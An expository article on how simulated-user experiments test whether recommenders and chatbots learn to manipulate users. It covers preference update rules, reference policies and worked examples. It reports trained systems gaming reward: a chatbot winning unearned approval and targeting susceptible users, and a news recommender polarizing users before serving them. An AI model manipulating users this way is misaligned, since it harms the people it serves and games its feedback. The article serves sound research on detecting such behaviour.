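# How findings of manipulation in simulated users depend on the assumed user dynamics and population

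## What a simulated manipulation finding claims

Recommender systems select the posts, videos or products a person sees, and chatbots write replies. Developers tune both on user signals such as clicks, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings. A system can increase these signals by getting better at serving what the user already wants, or by changing the user so that they become easier to please or more likely to approve. Researchers call changing the user in this way manipulation, and they do much of their work on it in computer simulations. They write a program that stands in for a person, train a system on the program's responses, and check whether the system has learned to change the simulated person in ways that increase the signals.

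In an experiment with simulated users, the researcher designs the users' behaviour as well as the test. Training will not produce manipulation if nothing the system does can change a simulated user's tastes or judgement. But if a small influence on the user increases the system's reward for a long time afterwards, a competent training method will probably find it. A report that a system "learned to manipulate its users" can therefore mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

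### The training loop

A *simulated user* is a program that receives a system's outputs and returns clicks, ratings or replies. It contains a *preference state*, the variables that determine what it will like or click next. The *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which the system chooses what to show or say. An experiment runs the two against each other:

1. The policy acts. It picks an item, a list of items or a reply, using the record of the interaction so far.
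2. The simulated user responds. A *choice rule* turns its preference state into an observable click, rating or reply.
3. The experiment converts the response into reward, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
4. An *update rule* moves the preference state in response to what the user has just seen.
5. The cycle repeats until the interaction ends. The training method then adjusts the policy towards whatever earned more reward, and a new round of interactions begins.

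*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes recommendation in terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from reward. The state is the user and the interaction history, the action is the recommended item, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition is how the recommendation affects the state.

The policy normally observes only the user's behavior, not their preference state. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal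 politics next. Their clicks depend on preferences that are not in the records, and recommendations may change those preferences.

Choice rules vary in complexity. In the simulator from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a user's preferences *u* and an item *x* are both lists of numbers, and the product *u·x* is the item's value to the user. Among equally common items, the chance that the user picks a given one is proportional to e^(β*u·x*), so a user with a larger β more consistently picks what they like best. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) uses one model for which item the user selects and another for how the user rates it afterwards.

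The loop carries over to chatbots with few changes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had one language model play the user and rate another's replies, then retrained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process. In two of their four settings the conversation ends after a single reply, so changing the user's preferences cannot increase the reward at a later step. The chatbot gains there by winning approval it has not earned. The paper calls this "feedback gaming" and considers "tampering" a better word for deeper and more lasting changes in a person. Both fall under the *manipulation incentive*, the extra reward a policy can earn by changing the user's preference state or judgement instead of serving it as it is.

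Where the payoff comes later, much depends on how far ahead the training looks. The *horizon* is the number of future steps, *H*, whose reward the policy is optimized for, and the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks reward for each step of delay. With reward *r*₁ at the first step, *r*₂ at the second and so on, training seeks to maximize the expected value of

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … + γ^(*H*−1)*r*_*H*.

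A *myopic policy* maximizes only *r*₁ at each step. It can still shift users as a by-product, but it cannot choose an action with lower *r*₁ now so that the user yields more reward later.

Some simulations don't train the policy inside the loop. Yao and colleagues took trained recommenders, held their parameters fixed and let simulated users interact with them for many steps. Such an audit measures what an existing system does to users of a given type. Evidence that a system *learns* to manipulate requires the training in step 5.

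### Why researchers simulate users

Suppose the customers of a food recommender eat more dessert every month. Yao and colleagues use this case to ask how anyone could tell whether the system caused the habit or only reflected it. The logs record what people ordered, but not what they wanted beforehand or would have come to want under another system, and the recommender's influence is confounded with these unobserved preferences. Carroll and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they wanted to test a method for estimating how a recommender shifts preferences, because real interactions never reveal the true preferences needed to check an estimate. In a simulator, researchers can read the preference state directly and compare the estimate with it.

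*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) compares simulation with user studies and with A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a live service to different customers. User studies are expensive and hard to repeat, since participants tire and learn. A/B tests can't evaluate a hypothetical system, because they need one that people can already use. With a simulated user, a researcher can restore the same starting state and test a second policy, or keep the policy and change a single parameter of the user.

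The most direct experiment would be to train a policy on real people until it manipulates them, but that would be unethical. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that tests on actual users would raise ethical questions, and Carroll and colleagues point to the cost and the risk of side effects in collecting data with unsafe policies. The ethical problem was acute for Williams and colleagues, whose scenarios include users who ask a chatbot for support while tempted by drugs or violence. Repeatedly deploying and retraining such a chatbot on real people would also have been very expensive.

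Simulated users can be informative without being realistic. Yao and colleagues consider realistic user models at least as hard to build as good recommenders, and they prefer to probe systems with deliberately simple users. One such user always accepts the top recommendation. Another picks at random and rates everything positively. It has no tastes of its own, so any trend in what it consumes must come from the recommender. Simple users can also uncover rare harms that an average would hide, such as a system that encourages skipping meals for dessert among the few customers inclined to do so. They cannot show how many such customers there are or how strongly real people would respond.

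### Three claims of different strength

A manipulation finding may support any of three claims. The *possibility claim* is that a given training method produces a manipulative policy under at least one set of user dynamics. The *range claim* is that it does so across a stated range of dynamics, horizons and populations. The *real-user claim* is that the same thing will happen with real users.

One simulator is enough to show that manipulation is possible, provided the experiment separates it from ordinary good service. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the policy can influence the user's preferences and would gain reward by doing so. This describes the incentive and does not guarantee that training will produce a policy that acts on it. A trained policy "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training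 would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. A researcher can test for this in a simulator by switching off the rule that updates the user's preferences, training again, and comparing the two policies. A difference shows that the policy depends on its own influence over the user. The definition leaves open whether this influence harms the user.

Showing that manipulation can emerge has some value, because even a claim of possibility can fail. Williams and colleagues started with a chatbot that its developer had already trained for safety and that showed almost no problematic behavior. Their method could find more rewarding replies only by random sampling, yet harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds of training. When they tried interactions of up to ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with interactions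 of one or two steps. They attributed this to a weak optimizer, which is plausible, and it shows that such results depend on the training method as well as the simulated user.

Researchers often choose user dynamics that bring out the incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up their simulation so that a reinforcement-learning recommender would act on this incentive, and that not every real setting will have that property. This choice is legitimate for showing that manipulation is possible, but the positive result gives no information about how common such settings are.

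A range claim requires many experiments. The researcher states which update rules, choice rules, horizons and mixtures of users count as reasonable, trains a policy under each, and reports where manipulation appears and where it does not. This is called *sensitivity analysis*, and how much it can show depends on what the researcher varies. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their trained policy on four kinds of user not used in training, and the same strategy appeared. All four started with different tastes but followed the original update rule, so the check covers variation in starting preferences but not in dynamics. Testing an old policy on new users also differs from training a new policy on them, because training might produce a different strategy or no manipulation at all.

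*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates recommendation under several update rules taken from psychology. When familiarity breeds liking (the mere-exposure effect), the simulated preferences circle. Under operant conditioning, in which reward shapes later preference, they oscillate. Adding hedonic adaptation, a tendency to return to a baseline, draws them back towards where they began. Most of these effects remain when the recommender knows the user's preferences perfectly, so estimation error is unlikely to be the cause. These results don't establish whether a trained policy manipulates users, but they show how much the choice of update rule can alter the path of a simulated user's preferences.

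Agreement across a range of user models supports a finding only within that range, because models that share the same mistake about people can all produce the same wrong result. A claim about real users therefore needs evidence from outside the simulators that people's preferences or judgements change roughly as the update rule assumes, that the change lasts long enough for the system to gain by causing it, and that a deployed system finds and exploits this opportunity.

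Balog and Zhai consider a simulator valid when its behavior matches what researchers observe in real users. They add that it need not be perfect, because ranking two systems requires less accuracy than measuring the benefit of either. That tolerance helps little with manipulation, because two update rules can reproduce the same past clicks and still diverge once a new policy starts influencing the user, as Alice and Bob do at the fourth article. Carroll and colleagues face a version of this problem when they train a user model on historical interactions, since the model must predict responses to sequences of recommendations that no earlier policy produced.

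Recent comparisons of real and simulated chatbot users give further reason for caution. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that the model is more sycophantic than the user in human conversations, but less sycophantic than the user in simulated ones. The influence that user and model have on each other also differed in size and direction between the two settings, so simulated conversations may drift further from human ones the longer they run. This could bias a manipulation experiment either way. An over-agreeable simulated user may reward flattery too readily, or it may approve of everything and leave the chatbot nothing to gain by manipulating it. *HumanLM* (2026) reports that existing simulators mostly imitate how people write and miss the underlying beliefs and emotions, the parts of the preference state that a manipulative policy would try to change.

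Evidence from real users supports parts of the mechanism. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in live use, reports that people tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, and that models trained to predict those ratings picked up the bias. The developers judged such signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. This supports the premise that real users' approval can reward something other than good help, but it does not show that anyone's preferences or judgement changed.

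In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to target *susceptible users*, whose state or feedback it could change in ways that raised its reward (the paper's term is "gameable"), even when they made up only 2% of the population. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter to anyone who finds it plausible that a small fraction of real people give such feedback. This argument requires readers to assume less about the average person, but it still requires real susceptible people to respond similarly to the simulated ones and to show some *cue*, observable information that lets the policy tell them apart from other users.

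### A numerical example

The incentive is easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand. The numbers below are illustrative. The 30 steps and two starting click rates match one of the users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where partisan users grow more attached to their own side after seeing content from the other. The size and timing of the shift are invented.

A user clicks on an item of a preferred kind with probability 0.4 and on an item of an opposing kind with probability 0.1. A policy shows the user one item at each of 30 steps and receives a reward of 1 per click. Five opposing items in a row change the user's preference state, and from then on the user clicks on preferred items with probability 0.6. The policy can show preferred items throughout, or it can first show five opposing items to change the preference state and then show 25 preferred ones.

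| | Serve the user as it is | Invest first |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Steps 6–30 | 25 × 0.4 = 10.0 | 25 × 0.6 = 15.0 |
| Expected clicks | 12.0 | 15.5 |

The investment loses 1.5 clicks over the first five steps, because it earns 0.5 clicks instead of 2.0. It gains 5 clicks over the remaining 25 steps, because each preferred item now brings in 0.2 more. The manipulation incentive is the net gain of 3.5 clicks. It is best to invest at the very start, since each step of delay loses 0.2 clicks. The reward does not include the user's preferences, but a method that maximizes clicks over the whole interaction will still favor the opposing items.

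With these figures, the possibility claim holds if the training method is good enough to find the better plan. The result depends on assumptions not shown in the arithmetic.

The first is persistence. The click rate stays at 0.6 for all 25 remaining steps instead of drifting back towards 0.4. If the user recovered at once, the policy would lose reward on the investment and gain nothing in return.

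The result also depends on the horizon. The calculation weights clicks at all 30 steps equally, which means a discount factor of 1. A myopic policy compares 0.4 with 0.1 at every step, so it never shows an opposing item.

The example also assumes that all users are identical. They all start with the same two click rates and prefer the same kind of item, so the policy uses no steps to identify what kind of user it has.

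Finally, the simulation assumes that five opposing items always move every user. If a user does not respond to them, the same plan earns 0.5 clicks in the first five steps and 10 in the rest, for a total of 10.5, while serving that user as they are would earn 12.

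## Choosing the measure and the comparison before varying anything

In the numerical example, a policy that first spends five steps on opposing items yields an expected 15.5 clicks instead of 12. To say that this policy "manipulates" the user, a researcher must also choose an outcome measure, which turns a run of the simulation into a number; a *reference policy*, which is the policy or condition against which the researcher measures the shift in users; and a threshold for how large a difference counts as manipulation. Changing any of these can change the conclusion, even when the simulated users stay the same.

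The choice of measure can change which plan scores higher. Investing earns more clicks than serving the user as they are. But if the researcher counts the clicks that the same items would have earned from a user who still had the original tastes, investing scores 10.5 and serving scores 12, the same figures as for a user who never responds to the plan.

The choice of reference policy matters as much. Investing moves 100 percentage points more users than a policy that shows only preferred items, which never moves anyone. A recommender that picks between the two kinds of item by coin flip moves about 37% of users, because it shows them five opposing items in a row at some point in 30 steps. Investing moves about 63 percentage points more users than that recommender. With a threshold of 75 points, the researcher would report manipulation in the first comparison and none in the second.

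### Preferences on a circle

Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on simulated users. Each user's preferences and each item are represented by arrows of length 1 on a circle, so the item's value to the user, *u·x*, is the cosine of the angle between them. The value is 1 when the arrows coincide, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The users' initial preferences are spread around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

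Each interaction lasts 10 steps. At each step the recommender chooses one of six slates, which are mixtures of content centred on different parts of the circle, and the user picks an item. The parameter β in the choice rule sets how consistently users pick what they like best. It varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 near 80° and 4 near 270°. When a slate contains every direction in equal amounts, average engagement per step is about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°. A recommender can therefore nearly double the engagement it gets from the same slate by moving a user from around 80° to around 270°.

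The update rule adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. The simulated users expect later slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that such slates would satisfy. They weight satisfaction under their present preferences at 0.9 and under the new ones at 0.1, so their preferences change gradually.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately made β uneven to bring out a built-in incentive to make users more predictable. They acknowledge that real settings may lack this incentive.

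They trained the recommenders with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning (RL) algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The myopic and RL recommenders used the same code but different discount factors, 0 for the myopic one and 0.99 for the RL one. The RL recommender drove users away from their initial preferences and gathered them in one region of the circle. The myopic one pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other region.

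### Three scores for the same recommendations

Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender in three ways. All three scores use the items *x*ₜ that users picked under the recommender being tested. They differ in the preferences by which they value those items:

- *Engagement under current preferences*: the sum over all steps of *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ, where *u*ₜ is what the user prefers at step *t*.
- *Engagement under initial preferences*: the sum of *x*ₜ·*u*₀, where *u*₀ is what the user preferred at the start.
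- *Engagement under "natural" preferences*: the sum of *x*ₜ·*v*ₜ, where *v*ₜ is what the same user would have preferred at step *t* after seeing random recommendations.

Suppose a user's preferences have moved from 130° to 270°, and the user picks an item at 270°. The item scores 1 under current preferences and −0.77 under initial ones. If random recommendations would have moved the user's preferences to 80°, the item scores −0.98 under natural preferences.

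The researchers also trained a second, "penalized" version of each recommender. Its reward is the sum of the three scores with equal weight, so it loses reward when it serves tastes that the user would not otherwise have had. The table gives the total for each interaction, averaged over 1,000 interactions, with standard errors below 0.1.

| Score | Myopic | RL | Penalized myopic | Penalized RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
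| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

With identical simulated users, the RL recommender scores higher than the myopic one on engagement alone (7.49 to 5.71) but lower on the summed measure (6.33 to 9.69).

The reversal depends on the weight given to the two added scores. The RL recommender gains 1.78 on the current-preference score and loses a total of 5.17 on the added scores. If each added score counts for less than about a third as much as the current-preference score, the RL recommender has the higher total again. Carroll and colleagues present equal weighting as a way to hedge between several reasonable definitions of value and do not claim it is the correct one.

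Penalized RL has the highest sum, 16.05, but it was trained to maximize that sum, so the result shows that training succeeded. Its engagement is 2.21 points lower than that of the unpenalized version. The users' preference paths, which stayed visibly closer to both references, are better evidence that the users fared differently. The penalized myopic recommender is odder because it gets more current engagement than the unpenalized one (6.20 against 5.71). It looks only one step ahead, so the penalty's effect on later steps is an unplanned result of the dynamics, and Carroll and colleagues call its behavior somewhat arbitrary.

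They summarize the sums by saying that RL is 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which is 40% worse than penalized RL. These percentages are hard to interpret because each of the three scores can range from −10 to 10 over ten steps, so the sum has no natural zero. Adding a constant to every score would change the percentages without changing anything in the simulation. Differences in points are safer to report.

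### What a wrong user model changed

Carroll and colleagues also ran two tests of how well their method works when it has to estimate preferences from slates and choices, as it would with real users. The two tests support different conclusions.

In the first test, they gave the method a wrong choice rule, with β values that differed from those of the simulated users. It still predicted the users' preferences nearly as well as an ideal observer who knows the true dynamics, although larger errors in β made its predictions worse. They also found that a less accurate choice rule predicts the users' choices less well, which is useful because researchers can observe choices even when they can't observe preferences. They tested only the prediction of preferences and did not train recommenders under the wrong choice rule, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking of recommenders would stay the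 same.

In the second test, the researchers replaced the true update rule with a neural network trained on 7,500 recorded interactions to predict how preferences change. They used the network in place of the simulated users to train the RL recommenders, to score them, or to do both. The table shows the summed measure.

| RL recommender | Scored with true dynamics | Scored with learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|
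| Trained on true users, unpenalized | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on true users, penalized | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on learned model, unpenalized | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on learned model, penalized | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender scored far above the unpenalized one whichever dynamics Carroll and colleagues used for training and scoring, and they emphasize this stable ordering. But the two penalized recommenders swap ranks between the columns, so the ordering is not stable for close comparisons.

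The values changed much more. The learned model more than doubled the worst recommender's score, from 3.36 to 7.17. For the recommenders trained on true users, it shrank the advantage of unpenalized RL in current engagement from 2.21 points to 0.16, so most of the apparent benefit of shifting users disappeared. It also raised the unpenalized recommender's score under natural preferences from −1.09 to 2.05. A researcher who flagged any recommender with a negative score would have flagged this one under the true dynamics but not under the learned ones.

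Two features of the test limit how far the stable ranking generalizes. The test left out the myopic recommenders, so RL and myopic training were compared only under the true dynamics. The training data were also favorable. In half of the recorded interactions, the system showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time, which gave the network many examples of how users change under the reference condition. A company whose records come entirely from recommenders tuned for engagement would have to estimate those changes from much less relevant data.

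### What counts as no influence

Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude reference. People's tastes change for many reasons, so a measure that compares later preferences with initial ones flags changes caused by learning, ageing or boredom as well as those caused by manipulation. A system optimized only for this reference would try to keep its users' preferences from changing.

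It might not even manage that, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows with small worked examples. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that maximizes reward as Derek initially judges it will motivate him to become a poet, and he will then dislike the life. The assistant has served his initial preferences perfectly and changed them in the process. In another, Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he wants. If he later loses interest, a system with the same objective will try to draw him back in.

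The circle experiment contains a mild version of Derek's problem. The penalized RL recommender scores 6.21 under users' initial preferences and only 5.28 under their current ones, so its recommendations fit the initial preferences better. Carroll and colleagues use the gap between these two scores as the distance from the reference, and here it is negative. A gap of zero also doesn't prove that preferences stayed the same. If a user moves from 130° to 270° and picks an item at 200°, the item scores 0.34 under both preferences, so the gap is zero despite the shift.

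The second reference, random recommendations, allows for ordinary change. Carroll and colleagues ideally want to know how preferences evolve in a person who can see all available content and has full control over their own development. Since no such person exists, they use random slates, which at least remove the recommender's ability to steer. But the update rule still responds to whatever those slates show. The coin-flip recommender in the numerical example changes more than a third of its users. In the circle experiment, random recommendations move users towards 80°, partly because the researchers put a peak in β there. "Natural" preferences therefore also depend on the simulator's assumptions, and changing the update rule will change both the reference and the results for the policy under test.

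Another possible reference is the "organic model" in *Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024), in which users choose from the whole catalogue without a recommender. These users know the items only imperfectly, but the model still requires an assumption about how people find things unaided. Carroll, Foote and colleagues define influence relative to an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. A policy influences the user if it changes the probabilities of the paths the user's preferences might take, compared with inaction. They acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice. For a chatbot, it might mean silence, a refusal, a plain factual reply or the user never opening the application, and each would give a different baseline.

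Even if we knew exactly how users would have changed without the system, using that as the standard would penalize a tutor or a therapy chatbot for the changes people use it to achieve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that an objective tied to natural change forgoes improvements beyond it, and can still reward undesirable influence if the preferences people develop naturally happen to favor that influence.

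Every reference has known faults, so a finding is easier to interpret if the researcher reports the shift against at least two. In the circle experiment, the four recommenders rank in the same order against both references, which is more informative than a ranking against either one alone. If the order had differed, that would have shown that the ranking depends on the choice of reference.

### Measures of choices

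A policy can also exploit users without changing their preferences. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) simulate travellers who choose between three forms of transport. The first is the user's favorite when each is shown alone, the second is slower but cheaper, and the third is a decoy, similar to the second but worse in both time and price. If the list opens with the second option and its decoy, the second looks better by comparison. The average click rate rises slightly, from 0.256 to 0.264, while the share of clicks that go to the favorite falls from 50% to 24%. The traveller's tastes don't change, so a measure of preference shift would be zero, and clicks alone would show a small improvement in service.

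To capture such cases, Zhu and colleagues combine the click rate *C* with the favorites' share of clicks *F* and compare both with an "unbiased" ordering of the same list, marked U:

ManiScore = exp( max{(*F*_U − *F*)/(*F*_U + *F*), 0} + max{(*C* − *C*_U)/(*C* + *C*_U), 0} ).

The score is 1 when clicks do not rise and the favorites keep their share, and it grows as clicks increase or fewer of them go to favorites. The unbiased list used for comparison contains the same items in descending order of click probability, so the score cannot detect a recommender that manipulates users through which items it selects. For interactions of several rounds, Zhu and colleagues add a separate measure of preference shift, which compares the user's initial ranking of favorites with the ranking in a later round. It runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for entirely different ones.

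Coppolillo and colleagues measure drift in what people consume. Their simpler measure, Delta Target Consumption, is the share of a user's items that belong to some target category, such as harmful content, after the simulation minus the share before it. Their Algorithmic Drift Score uses the probabilities with which the user passes from one category to another. With two categories, let *a* be the probability of ending on target content after starting there, and *b* the probability of ending on it after starting elsewhere. The score is

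*ab* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1.

The score describes where a user tends to end up, and its formula doesn't include the user's earlier behavior. The researchers interpret a score of 0 as unchanged preferences, but someone who has always chosen target content 80% of the time, and continues to do so, has *a* = *b* = 0.8 and a score of 0.6. To measure drift, a researcher must subtract the same user's score under the organic model.

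### Setting the threshold

Carroll and colleagues suggest flagging a recommender for further investigation if the shifts it induces differ significantly from the safe ones, but they don't specify how large the difference must be. Under the inaction-based definition, any difference in probabilities counts as influence, so almost every useful system would qualify. In a simulation with finitely many users, even two batches that both saw the reference policy will differ a little by chance. The spread between such batches sets a minimum, since a smaller measured shift can't be distinguished from chance.

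Above this minimum, choosing the threshold is partly a moral judgement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that changing the story in Bob's case, while keeping every number the same, can make the influence look desirable. They propose a strict standard that avoids some of this difficulty. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the user that could come about, judging by its own preferences, rates the policy at least as highly as inaction. This standard allows influence that all the versions consider beneficial, but in cases like Bob's, where the versions disagree completely, only inaction meets it.

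A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. If the researcher instead fixes the measure, the reference and the threshold before training begins, later changes in the verdict come from the users or the training, whose effects the researcher wants to study.

### Incentive and learned behavior

A trained policy may leave its simulated users unchanged because changing them would not increase the reward, or because training did not find a way to increase it. An incentive to change users exists if the best possible policy would change them, which depends on the simulated users and the reward. What a particular algorithm learns also depends on its starting point, its data and the amount of training.

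Carroll, Foote and colleagues define an incentive for influence as present when *every* optimal policy makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would under inaction. This definition also covers side effects. Suppose a listener grows fonder of jazz by hearing it, and a recommender would play jazz anyway because the listener already likes it best. Every optimal policy then changes the listener, even though the change is not the reason for playing jazz. To isolate the manipulation incentive, a researcher can subtract the most reward obtainable without changing the user from the most obtainable overall. In the numerical example, this difference is the net gain of 3.5 clicks.

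A researcher can calculate the optimal policy for a model this small exactly, rather than having to learn it, by working backwards from the last step. The table for this calculation has 180 entries, one for each combination of steps remaining (1 to 30) and user condition (zero to four opposing items in a row so far, or already moved). With one step left, the best choice is a preferred item, worth 0.6 clicks if the user has moved and 0.4 otherwise. With two steps left, the value of each option is its immediate clicks plus the entry for the condition it leads to, and the higher value goes into the table. Continuing back to the first step gives a total of 15.5 clicks and shows that every optimal policy opens with five opposing items.

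A learning algorithm could easily miss this incentive. Compared with always showing preferred items, starting with one opposing item reduces clicks by 0.3, two by 0.6, three by 0.9 and four by 1.2, but starting with five increases them by 3.5. An algorithm that improves its policy by small changes would therefore find the gain only if it happened to try all five together. If it shows an opposing item at random one time in ten, it will show five in a row in only about one interaction in 4,000. A policy that got 12 clicks after such training would look harmless, but the exact solution shows that the incentive existed and the training missed it.

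If a trained policy moves users but some optimal policy would not, the cause is a quirk of training and may disappear with more training.

The travel simulation shows how much learned behavior can vary while the users stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues trained two ranking algorithms on recorded lists, some of which exploited the decoy. DeepFM scores each item separately, while SetRank takes the whole list into account. When all the training lists exploited the decoy, SetRank earned more clicks than DeepFM and sent a smaller share of them to favorites. The decoy's benefit stayed the same as the researchers raised the proportion of such lists from none to all, but DeepFM's behavior changed gradually and SetRank's switched abruptly somewhere between 40% and 60%.

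Carroll and colleagues' RL recommender, trained with PPO, scored 7.49, but the best possible score may be higher. Its lead of 1.78 over the myopic recommender also doesn't isolate the incentive to manipulate, because a recommender that plans ahead can gain by learning what a user likes as well as by changing it. Their model is small enough to separate these two gains. It divides the circle into 36 directions, so if the planner could see each user's preferences, working backwards from the last step would involve 36 positions, 10 steps and six slates, or 2,160 cases. The result would be an upper limit on any recommender's score with those slates. Repeating the calculation with preferences held fixed would show how much of that limit comes from changing users, because a planner that already sees their preferences has nothing to learn about them.

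Most chatbot experiments can't be solved exactly, because a conversation between two language models has too many possible states to list. A researcher can still write a manipulative policy by hand and run it on the same simulated users. If it earns more reward than the best available honest policy, that is good evidence of an incentive to manipulate, whether or not training discovers it. If it earns less, that is weaker evidence against one, because a better manipulative policy might have earned more. This check would help in cases like the longer conversations studied by Williams and colleagues, who attributed the lack of additional harm to a weak optimizer.

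## Changing how users choose and how their preferences move

After fixing the measure, the reference policy and the threshold, a researcher can next vary the simulated user. The update rule determines whether a policy can steer preferences, and the choice rule determines whether steering them earns reward. Published simulations use very different versions of both rules.

### Five update rules

In the formulas below, *u*ₜ is the user's preferences at step *t*, and *x*ₜ is the item they see at that step. The product *u*·*x* is the user's rating of an item. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast preferences move.

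The simplest rule leaves preferences fixed:

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ.

A policy gains nothing by targeting the preferences of a user whose tastes are fixed, but it can still influence what the user consumes. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) simulated such users, who estimate an item's value from several noisy signals, including the recommendation. Recommendations based on past consumption drew them towards the same popular items.

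Under *attraction*, preferences move towards whatever the user sees:

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + α(*x*ₜ − *u*ₜ).

Each item shown closes a fraction α of the gap. With α = 0.1, seven showings of the same item close just over half of it. This formula comes from *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, where Curmei, Haupt and colleagues use it to represent the mere-exposure effect. They cite an experiment in which people rated the shapes of invented products 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale per additional exposure. The increase was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity, so a realistic α may vary widely with the setting.

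A user who follows this rule and sees the same item often enough ends up rating it at about *x*·*x*, whatever they liked at the start. A policy that maximizes long-run ratings therefore leads users towards the items with the highest *x*·*x*. It gives up reward early on only if the user initially prefers something else.

*Backfire* works the other way round, because content from the opposing side strengthens the user's attachment to their own. In the version that Kasirzadeh and Evans use, θₜ is the probability that a partisan user clicks on an item from their own side. After an opposing item,

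θₜ₊₁ = min(*p*θₜ, 0.75),

where *p* is slightly greater than 1. After any other item, θ stays the same. A policy can exploit this rule by first showing content that the user doesn't want and collecting the extra clicks later. The running numerical example uses a simplified version of this rule.

*Operant conditioning* makes the direction of change depend on whether the item is better or worse than the user expected:

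*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + α|*s*ₜ|(sign(*s*ₜ)*x*ₜ − *u*ₜ).

The surprise *s*ₜ is the arctangent of the current rating minus the expected rating, which is an average of past ratings that gives more weight to recent ones. A pleasant surprise moves preferences towards the item, and a disappointment moves them towards its opposite. The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the reverse order, which contradicts the paper's explanation and appears to be a mistake. A policy could exploit this user by showing mediocre items to lower expectations, so that a good item then shifts preferences more. This effect would be hard to sustain, because each pleasant surprise raises the expected rating that the next item has to exceed.

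*Hedonic adaptation* returns the user to a baseline *b*:

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + α(*b* − *u*ₜ).

The item *x*ₜ does not appear in the formula, so no policy can exploit this rule alone. Combined with another rule, it gradually reverses any shift the policy has produced, so the policy must quickly make up for what it gave up to produce the shift or keep renewing it.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

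The backfire rule produced one of the best-known positive findings. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a news recommender with three sources (left-wing, centrist and right-wing) and five kinds of user. The table gives the users' initial click probabilities.

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
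| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An interaction lasts 30 steps, with one recommendation per step and a reward of 1 per click. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the simulator multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing items by the polarization factor *p*. Right-wing users respond to left-wing items in the same way. The factor varies uniformly between 1.01 and 1.10, so the average increase is 5.5%. The researchers call the cap of 0.75 arbitrary. They added it because users who click on everything from their own side seemed unrealistic. The discount factor, which appears only in the appendix, is 0.999, so a click at step 30 counts for 97% as much as a click at step 1.

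The recommender doesn't have access to these probabilities. Its input is six counts: how many items it has shown from each source and how many of those the user has clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with tabular Q-learning, which separately estimates the total future reward of each possible recommendation for every combination of counts. They avoided the neural-network version because it might settle on a good, safe policy even when a better manipulative one exists. Tabular Q-learning provably approaches the best policy if training continues long enough, but this guarantee assumes that the counts contain everything relevant to the user's next response. They omit the order of the recommendations and the user's hidden preferences, so the guarantee may not hold here. There are also almost two million combinations of counts to learn about.

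Each training interaction used one of the five users, picked at random. The researchers then ran the finished policy for 10,000 interactions with each kind of user. With left-wing users it went through three phases:

1. *Profiling.* For roughly the first quarter of the interaction, it tested the user's response to centrist and left-wing items.
2. *Polarizing.* For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing items, although the user seldom clicked on them.
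3. *Satisfying.* For the remaining half, it showed mostly left-wing items to a user who now clicked on them more often.

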